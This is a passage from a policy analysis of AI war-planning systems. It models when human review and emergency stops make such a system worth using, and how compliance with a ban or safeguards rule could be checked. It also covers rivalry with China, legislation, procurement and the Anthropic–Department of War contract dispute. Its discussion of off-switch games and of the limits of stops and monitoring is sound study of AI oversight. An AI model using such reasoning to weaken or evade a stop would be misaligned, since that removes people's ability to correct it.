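With *c* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.5, the average plan is worth +1. If the reviewers catch only 30 per cent of the bad plans, it is worth −0.5, which is worse than not using the system at all. Other combinations give these results:

| Share of bad plans caught (*c*) | Stop averts all the harm (*r* = 1) | Stop averts half (*r* = 0.5) | Stop averts a fifth (*r* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +1 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
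| 0.6 | +4 | +1 | −0.8 |
| 0.9 | +7 | +2.5 | −0.2 |

The original game corresponds to the column in which a stop averts all the harm, because the human decides before anything has happened, roughly as with a drone waiting for permission. A planner whose orders have already reached the units belongs further to the right, where a stop averts less of the harm. In this example, the system is worth using only if *c* times *r* is greater than 0.2, so a stop that averts less than a fifth of the harm can't make it worth using, however good the reviewers are.

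Replacing the staff can lower both numbers. Fewer and less practised officers catch fewer bad plans, and if nobody can make a new plan, a stop averts less of the harm to the division. An army could raise *r* by holding back orders. Perez suggests a compulsory interval between an instruction and its irreversible effect, during which an authorised person can intervene. This would suit fixed targets like the depot better than mobile ones.

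*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the model so that the human and the machine have different information. It proves that if the human has no relevant information that the machine lacks, the machine loses nothing by acting without asking. At the river, the officers' veto is valuable because of the patrol's radio call. If everything they know comes from the planning system's own screen, their veto adds much less. The proof assumes that the human and the machine have the same goal, so officers with no extra information could still usefully stop a system that gives too little weight to civilians.

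The worked example leaves out several things that matter in a headquarters, most importantly false alarms. If reviewers also stop a share *f* of the good plans, and those plans are then worth nothing, the average falls by 8*f*. With *c* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.5, stopping more than one good plan in eight would cancel the benefit. Stopping a good plan halfway through a river crossing could be far worse than getting no value from it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) therefore recommends safe procedures for resuming work after an unwarranted interruption.

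*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes a penalty each time the machine asks for review and each time the human checks, so asking about everything can be worse than asking selectively. The example also treats every plan as separate, although cancelling a strike changes the crossing that follows it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to decisions made over many steps, which is closer to a campaign.

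Finally, zero may be the wrong baseline. A system worth −0.5 would be an improvement on a tired human staff whose plans average −1, while even the system worth +1 would be worse than a full staff averaging +3. Putting dead civilians and lost hours on one scale also hides a moral choice. The example helps show how review and stopping affect each other, but it isn't a basis for setting policy.

### Withdrawing a system after fielding

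Human Rights Watch writes that a slower kind of stop, withdrawing a system that was fielded too early and proved unreliable, "is not a sufficient safeguard". The law requires attackers to foresee the effects of their methods well enough to distinguish civilians from soldiers, judge proportionality and take precautions. An attacker who can't foresee those effects is acting without the information the law requires, even if no civilian dies. Withdrawing the system can prevent later harm to civilians, but it doesn't make the earlier attacks lawful.

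Human Rights Watch welcomes "responsible iteration", but not on the battlefield against real people as a substitute for testing. This is a strong objection to learning about a planning system's faults from the strikes it plans. It also exposes a gap in the argument for an emergency stop, since a switch is useful only when something has gone wrong or is about to.

The best reply is that a planner differs from a weapon. A commander may be unable to predict which plan the planner will propose but still be able to foresee what the proposed strike would do, because the order names the target, the bombs and the hour. If officers check those facts independently, each attack can rest on enough information even though the software is partly unpredictable. Testing can't find every fault beforehand, and Human Rights Watch itself says that simulations and trials give only a partial picture. An army therefore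 also needs a way to withdraw a system.

An army could also test a planner during real operations by giving it the same reports as the staff and having it produce plans that nobody would carry out. Officers could compare its plans with the staff's each day and record every village the software had wrongly marked as empty. After several months, the commander would know much more about when to trust it.

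That reply is convincing for a headquarters that still has a staff, because independent checks need officers with their own sources and trials need human planners to work alongside the software. Once the army has dismissed these people, it has nothing to compare the next version of the software with, and a new fault may go unnoticed until it harms people living near a target.

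## Whether a ban or a safeguards rule could be checked and kept

A rule on machine staffs will have little effect unless somebody outside the headquarters can tell whether the army is following it. That might be a parliament, an ally or an inspector from a rival state. But an army that has dismissed its planners may not know how well it could plan without its software, and outsiders know even less.

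### What an outsider could observe

Arms control has mostly dealt with objects. Under the New START treaty, for example, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases and count warheads on missiles. Staff work is harder to check. A satellite can photograph the vehicles and aerials around a headquarters, but it can't show whether the officers inside write estimates or only forward them.

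| Evidence | What it shows about replacement | What it shows about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Staff numbers | Little, because officers can keep their posts and lose their skills | Roughly how large a fallback is possible |
| Doctrine | Which work officers are supposed to do | Who may stop the system |
| Software | What the system can do, but not whether people still can | Whether a stop function exists |
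| Logs | How long officers spent on each plan and how often they changed one | When people stopped the system and what happened next |
| Exercises with the system off | Whether officers can redo the planning in time | Whether the headquarters can halt safely and recall its orders |

Doctrine can differ from practice. One US official told Vincent about an order that nobody on a team may bring in a product without running it through AI at least once. The order changes how the team works, even though it isn't in any manual.

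Software is also hard to inspect because planning functions may not come as a separate product. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), an analysis of US military AI by Zhang Aoran, points out that generative AI can enter a headquarters through plug-ins, agents or modules inside other systems. An inspector who found a language model at a headquarters would still have to find out what officers used it for.

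Logs would provide more evidence. Zhang wants armed forces to keep five kinds of record for high-risk uses: the model's version and safety settings, the sources and dates of its data, its outputs with their confidence levels, the human reviews, and the commander's authorisation with the legal advice. If officers approved every plan within 20 seconds and never changed one, a parliamentary committee would have good reason to doubt that the officers were doing staff work. Long reviews would be weaker evidence that they were, since an officer can read a plan carefully without being able to write one.

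The most useful test of compliance with either rule is an exercise in which somebody switches the system off without warning. To pass under a ban, the officers would have to produce a new plan in time, while a safeguards rule with a modest fallback would require them only to halt safely. A ban is harder to check this way, because a headquarters that passes at its peacetime pace may fail at the pace of a war.

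A rival's inspectors are unlikely to see such an exercise up close, because learning how a headquarters stops its planning system, and how long it takes to recover, would also show them how to attack it. Under the Vienna Document of 2011, states in Europe and North America agreed to invite one another's observers to exercises of 13,000 troops or more, but those observers watch troops and tanks and don't see classified screens. Allies who share a headquarters could see much more, and could refuse to act on plans from a system that had failed. Parliaments can demand records and withhold money, although Zhang notes that even some members of Congress struggle to get full technical details of AI on classified networks.

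### Why a stop is easy to declare and hard to prove

To stop a planning system effectively, a government needs an off switch, someone who would notice the fault, and people who could plan afterwards. It can truthfully announce that it has the switch without showing that it meets the other conditions.

Drills provide better evidence, but many are needed. A headquarters that fails to stop its planning system one time in four would still pass ten independent drills in a row about 6 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that stops work at least 95 per cent of the time, an inspector would need to see 59 successful drills in a row. Few headquarters could spare the time, and a major software update or a change of officers would make the earlier results less relevant.

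An inspector could learn more from fewer drills by making them harder, for example by planting a false report, jamming the radios and leaving the officers to find the fault themselves. Even one failure in such a drill would be informative. A safeguards rule is therefore more useful for identifying bad headquarters than for certifying good ones.

### The rivalry argument

Even a rule that outsiders could check might not last. According to the rivalry argument, AI makes planning faster, and the side that plans faster wins. Because neither side can be sure that the other is keeping a ban, the argument goes, each government will expect the other to cheat and will cheat first.

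In *AI's New Frontier in War Planning*, a 2024 Belfer Center commentary, US officers Richard Farnell and Kira Coffey argue for speed. They write that no amount of technology in soldiers' hands can outfight an adversary with better and faster information, and that the greater risk is failing to be the first great power to use AI agents for war planning. They do not test their claim that speed decides wars. They want the agents to work with human planners, so their argument supports rapid adoption more than replacing staff.

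According to a Pentagon official cited in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026), the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used generative AI to write corps and division orders for Latin America in about six weeks. The work usually takes nine to twelve months. The time saved doesn't show whether the orders were any good, or whether having them earlier would have decided a battle.

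Planning is only part of the time an operation takes. In the river crossing, the full staff planned for 48 hours, and the first battalion crossed 27 hours after the commander approved the plan, for a total of 75 hours. A system that plans in ten minutes cuts the total to about 27 hours. If officers then spend six hours checking the plan, the total is about 33 hours, which is still 42 hours faster than with the full staff. Making the software ten times faster would save only nine more minutes, and the trucks would still have to drive to the river.

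The claim that faster planning wins is plausible when the opportunity to act is brief, such as a chance to strike a mobile missile launcher, but much weaker for operations that take days to carry out.

A ban on replacement would also leave a full staff free to use fast software. The army would give up the small headquarters and any tempo its officers could not keep up with. A government that fears a surprise attack may find that too much to give up, but it is less than the rivalry argument suggests.

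### What is known of Chinese command systems

For the United States, the main rival is China. Fudan University's analysis cites a study by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which examined 2,857 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups remain important suppliers, while newer companies have a growing role. The analysis also cites an October 2025 Reuters investigation that describes battlefield planning as one area where China is adopting AI. Both sources show interest and spending, but not that Chinese officers have stopped planning. The public material also leaves the systems' reliability uncertain.

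The most direct report came in 2024, when the South China Morning Post said that researchers at China's National Defence University had built an AI "commander" to run simulated campaigns and had confined it to the laboratory. Commanding in a wargame is some way from replacing a division's staff.

China has reasons both to break a ban and to keep one. Its military press has complained for years about officers who cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions, which makes planning software attractive. But the Communist Party controls the army through political officers and party committees, and may not want to hand planning to a system that they can't question. Anyone who predicts whether China would keep a ban is guessing, including American officials who predict that it would break one. Chinese analysts have better evidence about the United States, because it announced Agent Network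 in a press release.

### Whether fear of escalation could hold a limit in place

Rivals might still accept a limit if both feared that fast planning could start or widen a war by mistake. Their decision would depend on how they weigh that danger against the advantage of cheating.

Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, fast planning against a restrained rival at 3, fast planning on both sides at 1, and restraint against a fast rival at 0. It does better by keeping the ban if it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to keep it too. Verification helps by raising that confidence. If the government instead values fast planning against a restrained rival at 5, it does better by cheating whatever the rival does, and verification helps only if the government would lose something by getting caught.

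The first set of values is most plausible for plans that could threaten nuclear forces or the other side's leaders, where a mistake could be catastrophic for both sides. Presidents Biden and Xi's statement on human control of nuclear decisions is consistent with this. It is harder to believe that either government would give up an advantage at a river crossing for fear of escalation.

Military rivalry gives states less reason to break most of a safeguards rule than to break a ban. An army benefits from being able to stop faulty or hacked software even if its enemy has no such switch, so it has a reason to keep one whether or not anyone inspects it. The exceptions are a cap on approvals and a compulsory delay before orders take effect. Both protect civilians but slow the army somewhat, and a government that felt it was losing would probably drop them first.

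### Legislation and directives

Governments could enact a ban or a safeguards rule through national legislation without waiting for a treaty, and the CCW mandate covers only weapons anyway. The US Congress sets the size of the armed forces every year and can forbid spending on a particular purpose. It could, for example, withhold money for AI attack planning from any headquarters whose officers failed to redo a plan in an unannounced exercise. A committee could then check the exercise results without having to define AI or count planners.

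Congress has so far paid more attention to weapons than to planning systems. Zhang recounts a Senate hearing in May 2026 at which Senator Joni Ernst worried that AI targeting was merging with autonomous munitions faster than expected when Directive 3000.09 was written. The administration wanted to raise one autonomy group's budget from $225 million to $55 billion. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating".

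A minister could also impose either rule by directive, which would be much faster than passing a law but less durable, as the withdrawal of Biden's guidance on nuclear weapons showed. The current US leadership has also given little sign of wanting a ban. The Washington Examiner reports that Secretary Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A commander could claim to meet that standard even after replacing his whole staff with AI.

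### Procurement and legal reviews

Procurement is a good way to enforce a safeguards rule. A buyer can refuse to pay for a planning system unless it has a stop function, keeps its discarded plans and records each change to the model. The buyer can also require a second supplier. Michael told Vincent that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, though he was more worried about that model falling behind its competitors than about emergency stops.

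A contract is poorly suited to imposing a ban because it governs what the supplier delivers, not whether officers in the headquarters still practise planning. A ministry could make its own purchases conditional on a successful switch-off exercise, but it would need a directive or a law to impose that condition.

Legal reviews are not enough on their own to support either rule, because reviewers apply rules made by others. Once a safeguards rule existed, reviewers could enforce it, for instance by refusing to clear a retrained system until they had seen it stopped in an exercise. They could also enforce a ban if the law defined which planning functions people must be able to redo.

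### Suppliers' terms and the Anthropic dispute

Companies can also restrict how armies use their models. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War in early 2026 tested how effective such restrictions are.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the department already used Claude under terms that permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In January, Hegseth ordered officials, in his AI strategy, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27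 February to agree. It refused, and the government designated it a supply chain risk.

Anthropic's terms might have stopped Claude from planning attacks for autonomous weapons to carry out, but they did not stop a headquarters from replacing its intelligence section with Claude.

The courts have reached opposite results under different laws. In August, the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it publicly, although the department remained free to choose its suppliers. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion under a 2018 procurement law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the majority as writing that the department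 "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it. The department has meanwhile moved to other models.

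Critics of suppliers' limits object that companies should not decide how armies fight. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a mission-critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This objection is fair when a company could halt an operation partway through, but Anthropic could not. The court found that its restrictions were purely contractual, and that it had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model. The government version of Claude recorded risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

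The department's next agreements were closer to its own position. On 1 May 2026, the War Department, as the official release calls it, announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle would deploy AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The release does not define the phrase, which Oracle (2026) shortened to "lawful use" in its own announcement. On a plain reading, the phrase permits whatever the law does not forbid, and no law in force forbids an army from replacing its planners with AI. The release also says the systems will "augment warfighter decision-making", which describes a purpose but sets no limit.

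Individual contracts may include further terms. Zhang cites a Reuters report that Google's classified agreement allows its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose" while stating that it should not be used in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision. The agreement reportedly gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

Suppliers' terms can't enforce a ban or a safeguards rule. A company can build in a stop function and good logs, which would make a safeguards rule easier to follow, but it can't see whether officers use them or could still plan by hand. It could refuse to sell to an army that keeps no manual fallback, but the army could then buy from a competitor already on its classified networks.
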